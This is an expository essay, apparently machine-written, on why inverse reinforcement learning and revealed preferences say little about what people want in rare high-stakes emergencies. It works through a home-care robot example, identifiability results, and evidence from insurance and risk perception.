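# Inferring preferences about rare emergencies: why observed behaviour gives little guidance in unusual high-stakes situations

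## Learning preferences from behaviour, and what counts as a rare emergency

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from the choices they make, the tasks they demonstrate, and the judgements they give when asked. Any AI system that acts on a person's behalf needs some way to do this, because hardly anyone can write down everything they want in a form a machine could follow. Watching what people do instead works tolerably well for everyday matters, such as bringing tea to someone who orders it every morning.

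Preferences about emergencies are harder to infer from behaviour because people make thousands of ordinary choices for each emergency they live through. A record of someone's behaviour can be very long and still contain nothing about a fire or a stroke. A wrong guess can also do the most damage in these situations.

### From behaviour to a reward function

Most of the technical work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as lunch sitting uneaten on the table at noon. An action is something the program can do in that state, such as giving a reminder. A reward function gives each state or outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Designers can write this function for a board game because winning is clearly defined, but nobody can write it for most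 of what people care about. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe language model training as a case where the states and actions are easy to specify but the reward is missing, so engineers have to fill the gap with human data.

One way round the gap is imitation learning, which does without a reward. The system records what an expert does in each state and learns to do the same. But a mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy and can make further mistakes. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task.

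Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes sense of a person's observed behaviour, and the system then acts to score well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The approach is attractive because people's purposes tend to apply to more situations than their habits do. If a driver's reward function puts a high value on arriving and a very low value on hitting anyone, that has implications for roads the driver has never taken.

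Researchers now apply this method to language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a small classifier to distinguish a language model's answers from demonstrations written by another model, GPT-5.1, and used the classifier's score as a reward. Plain imitation of 4,000 demonstrations produced a model that beat the original in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training on the inferred reward raised that to 85.8%. The reward was based on eight numbers per answer, including its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A consideration that those numbers do not reflect cannot affect the reward, however many demonstrations there are.

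Comparisons are the other main source of data. A person picks the better of two outputs, and engineers train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output or act, to score the preferred output higher. Sun and van der Schaar point out that people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one, so comparisons take less effort to collect. They also provide a different kind of evidence. An observer infers revealed preferences from what people choose, while stated preferences are those people report, often in answer to hypothetical questions. A rater who compares two descriptions of a rescue is closer to stating a preference than revealing one, because the rater isn't facing a real emergency.

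Reward models can be weak on whatever their training data lacks. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that the parts of a reward model that handle rare preference scenarios get little training signal and tend to make overconfident predictions. Overconfidence is worse than vagueness because nothing prompts a confident system to stop and check. In robotics, *Position* (2026) compared reward models' scores with human rankings of robot behaviour. The models gave too much weight to signs of progress that were merely correlated with success in their training data, and too small a penalty to failures such as spilling food.

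Learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons both assume that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a reward function, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The usual version of this assumption allows for random mistakes, with people more likely to choose better options than worse ones. But people also make systematic errors, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include misjudging very high and very low probabilities among them. This is a problem when applying the theory to events that almost never happen.

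### Gabriel's statement of the problem

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, raised the difficulty about emergencies in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The paper surveys what AI systems might align with, from a person's instructions, intentions and preferences to interests and values. Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have practical advantages, because a system can observe the data directly and, once it has learned the preferences, respond in real time without waiting for instructions.

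Gabriel then makes two practical objections. The first, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, is that any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The second is that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people meet in real life. Preferences about rarely observed situations are therefore hard to model, even though such situations, emergencies for example, could be morally important. A footnote thanks Martin Chadwick for this second point. Gabriel gives it two sentences, then asks why revealed preferences should have any authority.

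The two objections are worth keeping apart, because more data helps with one of them more than the other. Degeneracy troubles inference even about breakfast. In practice a long record of breakfasts narrows things down enough to serve breakfast, and whatever ambiguity remains does little harm there. Rarity means that the record has a hole in it, and the many reward functions that agree about breakfast are free to disagree inside the hole. (Why the hole persists however long the ordinary record grows is the subject of the next section.)

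Gabriel's claim that preferences about rare emergencies are hard to model looks right, though his wording is perhaps a little strong. The claim allows for some evidence about these preferences. Buying a smoke alarm is an ordinary choice about an emergency, and some people live through emergencies and leave a record of what they did.

### Which situations are rare emergencies

In *Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies*, the legal philosopher François Tanguay-Renaud (2009) defines an emergency, in the ordinary sense, as a situation, often unforeseen, with a risk of significant harm and a need to act urgently to avert or reduce it. This definition doesn't require emergencies to be rare, so "rare" has to be defined separately. An ambulance crew deals with emergencies every day, and a system trained on the crew's records would have plenty to learn from.

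Political science offers a good model for defining a rare emergency. Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, complained that scholars called anything important a "crisis", and defined the term by three separate properties: a threat to high-priority goals, little time to respond, and surprise. He treated each property as a scale and drew the three as a cube, whose eight corners are the possible combinations of extremes. Real situations lie nearer to one corner or another. Keeping the properties separate lets one remove a single property and see what changes.

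Five properties matter here. A situation is rare if it seldom or never appears in the system's data. It is novel if it differs from the recorded situations in a way that bears on the choice. This qualification is needed because, as Hermann observes, every situation is novel if one counts all its properties. A resident's forty-first headache is a new event, but it is not novel in the sense used here. The stakes are high if a wrong act does great harm, and the harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it. Time pressure means that failing to decide will soon settle the matter.

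A rare emergency is a situation that seldom or never appears in the data and in which a wrong act causes large and often irreversible harm. Rarity and high stakes are necessary, while the other three properties come in degrees. Novelty makes it risky to extrapolate from past cases, irreversibility rules out learning from the mistake, and time pressure limits the chance to ask for guidance.

| Situation | Rare in the data | Novel | High stakes | Irreversible | Time pressure |
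|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resident found collapsed at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minutes |
| Buying a house | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Weeks |
| Routine intensive-care decision, in the staff's records | No | No | Yes | Often | Often |
| The same decision, in the patient's own record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Often |
| A new video game | At first | Yes | No | No | Harmless |

Buying a house is a borderline case. Most people buy very few houses, so their behaviour is little evidence of which one they would want, and a bad choice can cost them years of savings. But it is not an emergency by Tanguay-Renaud's standard, because nothing forces anyone to act immediately. A system that helps a buyer can ask, show the buyer three houses, and ask again, so it has little need to infer anything from thin data. This makes the gap in the data much less dangerous than in the case of a collapse,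 though it is just as real.

The gap is harmless in the video game. A program that has never played the game will misjudge it and lose, but it can start over and learn from the loss. Trial and error works best when a situation is new and nothing is at stake.

Whether an emergency counts as rare depends on the dataset. In intensive care, deciding to put a patient on a ventilator may be part of a normal week for the staff, even if the patient faces it only once in a lifetime. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a district of the Chinese city of Hefei where door sensors and smoke detectors monitor the homes of more than 600 older people who live alone. The system produces around a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per home every seven weeks. True emergencies must be rarer still, since an alert may mean only that a door has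 stayed shut for 24 hours. Community workers see alerts daily, and their pooled records could provide a good deal of information about how such events unfold and what helps. The records would not by themselves show what a particular resident would want. Inferring that from other people's wishes requires a prior, a set of starting probabilities about preferences, which brings its own difficulties.

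Hermann's cube also includes anticipation, which the five properties miss. His example of a crisis with high threat, short time and anticipation is the Berlin blockade of 1948. Months before Soviet forces cut the city's land routes, the American general Lucius Clay had proposed an airlift in case they did. When the blockade came, he called for flights to begin the next day. Such a plan can stand in for experience. Likewise, a patient who has written down what doctors should do after a stroke has removed much of the problem of inferring their preferences, even though the stroke is as rare and as urgent as before. The hard cases are those where nobody has left such instructions or the instructions do not fit what happened.

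### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about wishes

A robot that finds someone on the floor may be unsure what has happened and what the person wants done about it. Engineers have made far more progress on the first problem. In *From Companion to Guardian*, Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026) built an emergency system on a four-legged robot for older adults. It looks for signs such as a sudden drop of the body, prolonged lying or closed eyes, and listens for phrases like "I fell". If it detects enough of these signs, the robot asks "Are you okay?" and waits up to 60 seconds for an answer, or as little as 20 if several signs coincide. Someone lying down with closed eyes may be asleep, so that combination does not shorten the wait. The designers caution that such evidence "does not confirm that an emergency has occurred".

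All of this machinery deals with facts. For the user's wishes, the design has one fixed rule, which is to raise an alarm if the user stays silent. The tests (105 automated trials and 25 staged by a single researcher) checked that the rules and timings worked as intended, but not whether a given user would want the alarm.

Better sensors would not resolve the uncertainty about what the resident wants. Even if the robot could establish with certainty that the resident's heart had stopped two minutes ago and calculate the exact odds of survival, it would still be unclear whether the resident wants resuscitation. Conversely, a signed statement that the resident wants every possible treatment is no evidence of whether they are ill or napping. The two uncertainties call for different evidence, and a system that combines them into one confidence score will be unable to determine which kind it needs.

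Even behaviour during an emergency does not always show what a person wants. Meng and colleagues cite research on people who own alarm pendants, many of whom do not press the button in an emergency because they do not want to burden others. An observer who inferred preferences directly from behaviour would wrongly conclude that none of them wanted help.

### The resident on the floor

The example from here on is an invented home-care robot that looks after an older person who lives alone. Robots with some of its duties already exist. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes one on trial in a New Hampshire apartment. Several times a day, it prompts a man with dementia to eat lunch, drink water or exercise, and asks him to answer yes or no. A robot that learned from such answers would soon have many of them, nearly all about lunch, water and exercise.

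The invented robot also offers to call a doctor whenever the resident seems unwell. It has offered 40 times, for colds, a stiff knee, a rash and bad nights. The resident has said no every time, and the robot has respected that. The resident has never discussed emergencies with the robot or left written instructions about them. One afternoon the robot finds the resident collapsed on the kitchen floor and unresponsive. In this example, the collapse is real, and without treatment the resident will probably die.

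Two hypotheses explain the 40 refusals. The blanket-refusal hypothesis is that the resident rejects all medical rescue, as some people firmly do, and would want the robot not to intervene. The minor-complaints hypothesis is that the resident thinks doctors are a waste of time for a cold but very much wants to be saved from death.

Most readers will find the minor-complaints hypothesis far more likely because of what they know about people in general. There is also some support for treating emergencies differently. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, report an earlier focus-group study in which older adults and caregivers agreed that a care robot should put autonomy first, except where safety was at risk. But the robot's record of this resident gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis, since both predict the same 40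 refusals.

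## Why ordinary choices leave emergency preferences undetermined

Suppose the robot offers to call a doctor every day for the next eleven years, and the resident refuses each time, bringing the total to 4,000 refusals. If every offer concerns a minor complaint, these refusals are not much stronger evidence of a blanket refusal than the first 40 were. This is counterintuitive, but a short calculation shows why.

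### The likelihood of an ordinary choice

A system that reasons with probabilities revises its beliefs about a person's reward function by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function, D is the record of choices, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(R) is the prior, P(R | D) is the posterior, and P(D | R) is the likelihood, which is the probability that someone with reward function R would make exactly these choices. The record affects the posterior only through the likelihood, so if two reward functions give the record the same likelihood, their relative odds are the same in the posterior as in the prior.

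Calculating a likelihood takes a model of how people choose. In the usual model, the probability of an act grows exponentially with its reward:

P(a | R) = exp(β r(a)) / [exp(β r(a)) + exp(β r(b)) + …]

The denominator adds up the same expression for every option. The number β measures how consistently the person picks what they prefer. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost always take the best option. If a choice has later consequences, r(a) stands for the total reward the person can expect after doing a. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) credit this model to Ramachandran and Amir in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

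Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as cost, pain and the chance of survival, and one feature, with weight w, has the same value c for every option. Each term in the numerator and denominator of the fraction then contains the factor exp(βwc), which cancels. The choice probabilities are therefore the same whether w is zero or a million. This includes features that are absent from every option, for which c is zero. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that two sets of rewards produce the same choice probabilities, at a given β, exactly when they differ by one constant added to every option.

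If the feature cancels in every recorded choice, the likelihood of the whole record doesn't depend on w. The posterior on w then equals the prior, provided that the prior treats w as independent of the other weights. Without independence, the record can still shift beliefs about w. For example, whoever builds the prior might assume that people who hate waiting rooms are more likely than others to refuse resuscitation, but nothing in the record supports that assumption.

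### Forty refusals and four thousand

In an invented example, a doctor's visit for a minor complaint is worth −3 to the resident, including any good it does, going without is worth 0, and β is 1. The minor-complaints hypothesis puts a weight of 1,000 on survival, and the blanket-refusal hypothesis puts a weight of 0 on being saved by doctors. For a cold, the chance of survival is the same with or without a doctor, so the weight cancels. Both hypotheses therefore give a probability of about 95.3% to each refusal and about 14% to an unbroken run of 40. The likelihood ratio is 1, so if the odds in favour of the minor-complaints hypothesis started at 19 to 1, they stay there. A run of 4,000 refusals has a probability of roughly 1 in 10⁸⁴ under both hypotheses, so it also leaves the odds at 19 to 1.

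Refusing visits for colds doesn't show whether a resident would refuse help in an emergency, even if someone who rejects all medicine would refuse more reliably than that, perhaps 99.9% of the time. At that rate, 40 refusals would favour the blanket-refusal hypothesis by nearly 7 to 1, and 4,000 would settle the matter, but only because the two hypotheses now make different predictions about colds. A resident could also hate being fussed over for a cold, refuse 99.9% of the time, and still want an ambulance for a heart attack. Once the system considers that possibility, the refusals fit it as well as they fit blanket refusal, so they are evidence only of how much the resident dislikes visits for minor complaints.

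Many systems look for a single reward function that fits the data well instead of tracking a full posterior, often with a penalty on large weights to keep the fit stable. Since the weight on survival makes no difference to the fit, such a penalty pushes it to exactly zero, which is the blanket-refusal hypothesis. The robot would then predict a 95% probability that the collapsed resident would refuse an ambulance, the same figure as for a cold. A designer who saw only the 95% might think the robot had learned it from the data.

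### Degeneracy, the feasible set and partial identifiability

The difficulty of inferring preferences about survival is one instance of Ng and Russell's degeneracy, in which many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward function that gives every outcome the same score, which makes all behaviour optimal and therefore fits anyone's behaviour.

A less obvious example involves a reward function for making tea, for someone who discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. If we add 4.5 points for filling the kettle and subtract 5 points at the next step, when the person pours the water, the two changes cancel after discounting, and every plan is worth exactly what it was before. This is called potential shaping. It allows one free number for each state, so if an observer models a home with 1,000 states, there are 1,000 numbers that the observer cannot determine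 by watching a single person in that home, as Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Skalse and Abate show why this ambiguity rarely matters in everyday situations. If people choose according to the exponential model, a reward function learned from unlimited data correctly ranks all ways of behaving, but only in the environment where the system learned it. For example, the robot should make tea whether the person enjoys filling the kettle or only drinking the tea.

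*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the term "feasible set" for all the reward functions that fit the available data equally well. A demonstration by a perfect expert restricts this set to reward functions under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available. A judgement that one episode is no better than another restricts it to those that score the first episode no higher than the second. Each new piece of data can only remove candidates, because the combined feasible set is the overlap of the sets that fit each piece. If even unlimited data of a given kind leaves more than one candidate, the reward function is only partially identifiable from that kind of data.

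According to Lazzati and Metelli, who propose guarding against the worst member of the feasible set, most of the popular methods instead pick an arbitrary member and treat it as the true one. The penalty on large weights in the resident's case is one way to make that choice. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that when a system learns under one set of conditions and then acts where very different states can occur, the reward it has learned for those states will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's built-in biases.

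Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited observations of someone who chooses by the exponential model don't constrain the reward of unreachable events, meaning events that no way of acting ever leads to. Comparisons between whole episodes don't constrain it either. A collapse on the kitchen floor is reachable, so an observer with endless time would see the resident face every kind of emergency again and again, and would learn a good deal. But in a finite record, an event that hasn't happened yet adds as little to the likelihood as an event that can't happen, so theorems about unlimited data describe the optimistic case.

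A person who always chose perfectly would be harder to learn from, because they would never enter bad situations by mistake. Skalse and colleagues show that such a person's behaviour leaves the reward almost unconstrained in any state they avoid, except that the total value of entering that state can't be so high that they would have chosen to enter. Choices made at the edge of an emergency are therefore some evidence about the emergency, but they may show only that the person would rather stay out, not what they would want once inside.

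### Carrying a learned reward into new conditions

In this framework, we can describe the collapse either as a new state that the record doesn't contain or as a situation in which a familiar act has unfamiliar consequences. For example, waiting ten minutes to see how things develop is sensible when the resident has a headache but disastrous when the resident's heart has stopped. Under the second description, the collapse changes what engineers call the dynamics, the probabilities of what follows each act in each state.

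Skalse and Abate's Lemma 114 concerns what happens to a learned reward when the dynamics change. It assumes that the true reward depends on an act's outcome as well as on the act. For any act in any state where the new dynamics differ from the old, and for any number, some other reward function matches the true one exactly under the old dynamics but gives that act an expected immediate reward equal to that number under the new dynamics. Matching the old average is one equation in the rewards of the possible outcomes, and giving the act the chosen reward under the new dynamics is another. Both equations can always be solved together because the old and new outcome probabilities differ.

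The following example applies the lemma to waiting. The resident recovers nine times out of ten on an ordinary day but gets worse nine times out of ten after a collapse.

| | If the resident recovers | If the resident gets worse | Average, ordinary day | Average, collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward for waiting | +1 | −9 | 0 | −8 |
| Rival reward for waiting | −1 | +9 | 0 | +8 |

Someone with the true reward and someone with the rival reward would be equally willing to wait on ordinary days, so no number of ordinary days could distinguish them. After a collapse, the person with the true reward would be desperate for help, while the person with the rival reward would be delighted to be left alone. Hardly anyone would take the rival reward seriously, but it is consistent with all the observed choices.

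The lemma applies only to data that depend on an act's outcomes through their average. All the standard models of observed behaviour meet this condition, because a person choosing whether to wait has to go by what is likely to happen. The lemma doesn't cover comparisons between complete episodes, where a rater can see that one patient got worse and another recovered. It also concerns only acts whose consequences have changed. As a worst-case result, it shows that a bad rival reward exists, but not that a learning system would choose it. Within these limits, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old.

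In Skalse and Abate's analysis, even a small change in the environment can make inferred preferences misleading. They give the example of an agent moving across a grid. During training the floor is slippery, so a step to the right may carry the agent diagonally up or down instead. Two reward functions both make stepping right the best choice on this floor, but one of them rewards the diagonal slips and penalises the straight step. On a dry floor the agent no longer slips, and the two reward functions lead it in opposite directions. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a change in how heavily a person discounts the future.

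Potential shaping remains possible, and can cause a comparable problem, even if the reward depends only on the present state and act, a restriction that removes the freedom the lemma exploits. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, two acts and two experts. ("Regularised" means that the experts are modelled as liking some randomness in their behaviour, which leads to choice probabilities much like those above.) Both experts get 1 point for every step they spend in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, chance alone determines the next state. The second environment is the same, except that one act in state 0 shifts the odds very slightly.

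The negative of the true reward, which subtracts a point for state 1, fits the first expert perfectly. It fits the second with an error that shrinks as the slight shift in the odds gets smaller. But in a third environment, where actions do affect what happens next, a system guided by the negative reward scores about 4.81 below the best possible.

The example passes the standard mathematical test for identifiability, so an observer with perfect knowledge of both experts' behaviour could work out their reward up to a constant. But an observer whose knowledge is very good but imperfect may get the reward backwards, because the experts hardly ever face a choice that affects which state they end up in. The resident's 40 refusals have the same defect, since none of them affected whether the resident would live.

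### Extrapolating from familiar features

This argument may seem too strong, because people predict each other's wishes in new situations all the time, often knowing each other only from everyday life. An emergency also involves familiar things, such as pain, lost time, expense and strangers in the house, and people make everyday choices about all of these. If the reward is a weighted sum of such features, ordinary choices determine the weights, and the weights determine what the person wants in the emergency.

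This objection is right about many cases. Suppose the resident has a neighbour whose reward for medical treatment depends only on points of pain relieved and hours spent. The neighbour once spent two hours at the dentist to relieve three points of toothache. Unless that choice was a random mistake, one point of relief is worth more than 40 minutes of the neighbour's time. Now the neighbour breaks a wrist for the first time, and treatment would take five hours and relieve eight points of pain. Eight points are worth more than 320 minutes, which is over five hours. We can therefore infer from the dentist visit alone that the neighbour would want the treatment, even though the record contains no choice about a broken wrist.

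The calculation works because each extra point of pain and each extra hour counts as much as the last, and because nothing else matters. Suppose that two features interact. The neighbour has let plumbers into the house while well, and has lain helpless with flu while only a robot was there, but has never been helpless among strangers. Say that rescue is worth 5 points in itself, the presence of strangers subtracts 1 and helplessness subtracts 2. These add up to 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, so the robot should call an ambulance. But the neighbour may dread being handled by strangers while helpless, which would subtract another 10 and bring the total to −8. This extra term applies only when both conditions hold. It is zero for every option in the record, so it cancels from the likelihood, just as survival did.

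Thresholds produce the same problem. The neighbour may mind each hour in hospital equally up to a few days, but regard never living at home again as a different sort of loss. Mathematically, crossing a threshold is one more feature, with the value 0 before the threshold and 1 after it. If every recorded option falls before the threshold, this feature is always 0, so the recorded choices are consistent with any weight on it.

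So when extrapolation succeeds, it relies heavily on the assumption that values simply add up, which ordinary data can check only within the range of ordinary life. Rolland and colleagues show how this assumption helps by proving conditions under which two experts' behaviour identifies a reward made up of given features. The shorter the list of features, the easier those conditions are to meet. A designer can always get a definite answer about emergencies by making the list short enough, but whether that answer is correct depends on whether the list includes everything the person cares about.

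Extrapolating from ordinary choices seems reasonable when an emergency differs from everyday life mainly in degree, as a broken wrist or a flooded kitchen does. It is much weaker when the outcomes include death or permanent disability, the outcomes that make most rare emergencies matter. In the resident's case, the deciding feature is survival, which is absent from all 40 choices.

### Watching in more than one environment

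Even the effects of familiar features on a choice can be impossible to separate if the features always occur together. A doctor's visit takes up the resident's afternoon and also involves a physical examination. The resident's refusals to go for a cold suggest that the two together outweigh the benefits of a visit, but they can't show which the resident minds more. Offering a video call, which takes time but involves no examination, would help to find out. More generally, observing the same person under different conditions can resolve ambiguities that would remain however long we observed them under the same conditions.

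Rolland and colleagues state exactly when this works for experts who share a reward function but face different dynamics or discount the future at different rates. If the environments differ in the right way, two experts are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, which makes no difference to any choice. But if the environment contains a variable that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather, no number of experts can identify the reward completely. A person who hates rain and a person who is indifferent to it might behave identically, because neither can stop it. This uncertainty about the reward is harmless as long as nobody can influence the variable. It starts to matter when a machine can, for instance by preventing a stroke that the person had no power to prevent.

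Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different the environments have to be by defining an angle between them, which is close to zero when acts have nearly the same consequences in both. When the angle is large, a reward that fits both experts well will also do well under any other dynamics for the same states and acts. With a single expert, their guarantee covers only environments similar to the expert's own. Skalse and Abate find that even small changes can be unsafe, but they make different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and don't let the reward depend on what an act leads to. How much to rely on similarity depends on whether one thinks people's preferences meet those limits.

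Their guarantee is also weak for rare events. It requires every state to occur with at least some minimum frequency, and the error bound grows with the inverse square of that frequency. If the rarest state becomes a hundred times rarer, the bound becomes 10,000 times looser. They stress that this is a worst case and that the true error may be far smaller, but the guarantee is still weakest in emergencies, where it is most needed. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) tests its methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment and relies on a similar condition, that the original data cover the situations the system will encounter after the transfer.

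*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and has the learner request demonstrations in whichever environment should reduce its uncertainty most. In one experiment, methods learned from 100 demonstrations and were then tested in 1,000 new environments. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, the worst shortfall averaged about 0.18. Spreading the same number evenly over ten quite different environments cut it to about 0.03.

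When some of the ten environments were near-duplicates and others were outliers, spreading the demonstrations evenly for variety reduced the shortfall only from 0.24 to 0.20, while choosing the informative environments reduced it to 0.13. In another experiment, with random mazes, the learner often chose mazes that had no solution. An expert who could not reach any goal wandered at random, which showed that all the squares within reach were worth the same.

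Villin and colleagues also prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that make no difference to behaviour in any of the available environments, so reducing it requires different environments rather than more observation in the same ones. The resident's case is an example of this problem, which remains even on the generous assumption that the system already knows which features matter.

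Researchers can study people's choices in only a limited range of environments. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but researchers cannot cause a heart attack to see what the resident does.

Some ordinary choices, however, carry a small risk of death. Suppose the resident has chest pain that carries a 1% chance of death without a doctor, and that a doctor would remove the danger. On the earlier numbers, under the minor-complaints hypothesis, the visit is worth −3 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 7 to the resident, and the probability of a refusal is less than 0.1%. Under the blanket-refusal hypothesis, it is still 95%. Assuming that the resident understood the danger, a refusal would shift the odds by a factor of about 1,000 towards blanket refusal, turning 19 to 1 in favour of the minor-complaints hypothesis into about 55 to 1 against it. An acceptance would shift the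 odds by a factor of 21 towards the minor-complaints hypothesis. Either answer would give the robot stronger evidence about which hypothesis is correct than 4,000 refusals over colds.

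## What precautions and insurance reveal about feared events

People who have never had a fire buy smoke alarms, so a home robot could observe many choices about an event that may never happen. Survival doesn't cancel out of these choices as it did with colds, because buying an alarm lowers a person's chance of dying in a fire. The chest-pain example assumed that the resident and the robot both knew the danger was 1%. But an observer of real precautions rarely knows how large the person thought the danger was, which makes the choice much harder to interpret.

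### Probability times loss

Suppose a person pays $50 a year for a service that completely removes some risk. Let p be the yearly probability the person gives the event, and let L be the loss, meaning the sum of money that would be as bad to lose. If the person compares the price with the expected benefit, the purchase shows that

p × L ≥ 50

The amount a person pays for a precaution gives only a lower bound on the loss they fear, because they might have been willing to pay more. They must put the loss at $50,000 or more if they think the risk is 1 in 1,000, and at $5 million or more if they think it is 1 in 100,000.

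Offering the service at other prices doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Suppose Ana believes the annual risk of a house fire is 1 in 1,000 and puts the loss at $100,000, while Ben believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 and puts the loss at $10 million. Both would pay up to $100 a year to remove the risk and up to $50 to halve it, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by offering them alarms at different prices. Both stay in the feasible set described in the previous section. Once a fire starts, though, its probability no longer matters. If the only way to stop it were to flood a room with $1 million worth of paintings, Ben would want the room flooded and Ana wouldn't.

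To separate belief from value, the observer has to learn one of them another way. Insurance on goods with a market price comes close to revealing belief. Someone who pays $50 a year to insure a $1,000 bicycle against theft probably thinks the chance of theft is at least 5% a year. But the observer learns little from this about what the same person believes about strokes.

Sometimes it is enough to know that the loss is greater than zero. Suppose the resident had been paying $50 a year for a pendant that only summons an ambulance. Someone who rejects all medical rescue would have no reason to buy it, whatever they believed about the odds, except perhaps to reassure a worried daughter. The pendant would therefore be strong evidence for the minor-complaints hypothesis. It would be much weaker evidence about whether the resident would want a treatment likely to cause severe disability, since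 that depends on how large the loss is compared with the harm from the treatment.

The absence of a precaution is harder to interpret. A resident without a pendant alarm may not want to be rescued, but may instead think a collapse is unlikely, distrust the device or never have heard of it.

### What people believe about rare events

Taking p from official statistics works only if people's beliefs resemble those statistics. Often they don't, particularly when people learn about a risk from their own experience.

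In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied 100 students choosing between gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The other half had two buttons, each of which produced random outcomes from one of the gambles. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. One problem resembled insurance, with a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average. Among the students who read the odds, 64% chose it, compared with 28% of those who learned from the buttons.

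This happens in large part because people stop sampling early. The median number of presses was 15, or about seven per button. Someone who presses a button seven times, with a 10% chance of a large loss each time, has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Across all the problems, 78% of the students who used the buttons saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability.

Hertwig and colleagues said their students chose as if they underweighted rare events, and called for two different theories of risky choice. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, thought that call was premature. Prospect theory, the leading account of choices with stated odds, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the data using the frequencies each student had actually seen, most choices fitted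 the theory. In their own experiment, 46 students' estimates of the odds closely followed the frequencies they had sampled, with a median correlation of 0.97. On this view, people who ignore a rare danger usually haven't experienced it.

Later evidence mostly supports Fox and Hadar. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When people chose between a risky option and a safe one, learning from experience rather than from descriptions shifted their choices by about 20 percentage points, and by more when the rare outcome was rarer. When both options were risky, the difference nearly disappeared on one of the two measures. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference, but some of it remained when experiments virtually eliminated sampling error.

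For an observer trying to work out L, it matters little who is right, because either way the official probability is the wrong number to use. These experiments also used events that are common by the standards of real emergencies. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare. A danger that strikes 1 person in 1,000 each year will spare about 95% of people over 50 years. Suppose one of them acts as if the risk were 1 in 10,000, and turns down a $50 precaution. This shows only that the loss is below $500,000, but an observer who used the official figure would conclude that it was below $50,000. (People also hear about fires and strokes from others, which may push their beliefs in the opposite direction.)

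Disaster insurance suggests that something similar happens outside the laboratory. Most homeowners in California have no earthquake insurance, and sales of flood insurance tend to rise after a flood and fall in later years. A flood in the next town doesn't change what a house is worth to its owner, so the rise looks like a change in belief about the risk. Low uptake is weaker evidence, since owners may also find the premium too high or expect the government to help.

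Asking people how likely they think an event is doesn't reliably solve the problem. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation of rare events* reports experiments in which people underweighted rare events when making choices but overestimated their probability when asked to judge it. The contradiction persisted when people had accurate descriptions of the odds, although rewarding accurate judgements reduced it. Someone might report a risk of 1 in 100 while choosing as if it were 1 in 1,000. An observer who divided the price of a precaution by the reported risk would then underestimate the feared loss by a factor of ten.

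### The value of a statistical life

Economists use small precautions to put a monetary value on preventing a death. The standard measure, the value of a statistical life, is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If 100,000 people each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they spend $14.2 million and can expect to prevent one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the $14.2 million figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

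*Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* lists job choices and product purchases among the private decisions in which safety matters, and economists use both to estimate the value of a statistical life. For example, if a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,400 more than similar work, the estimate is $14 million. But this calculation takes the risk from accident statistics. If the workers believe the danger is only half as great, their choices imply a value of $28 million.

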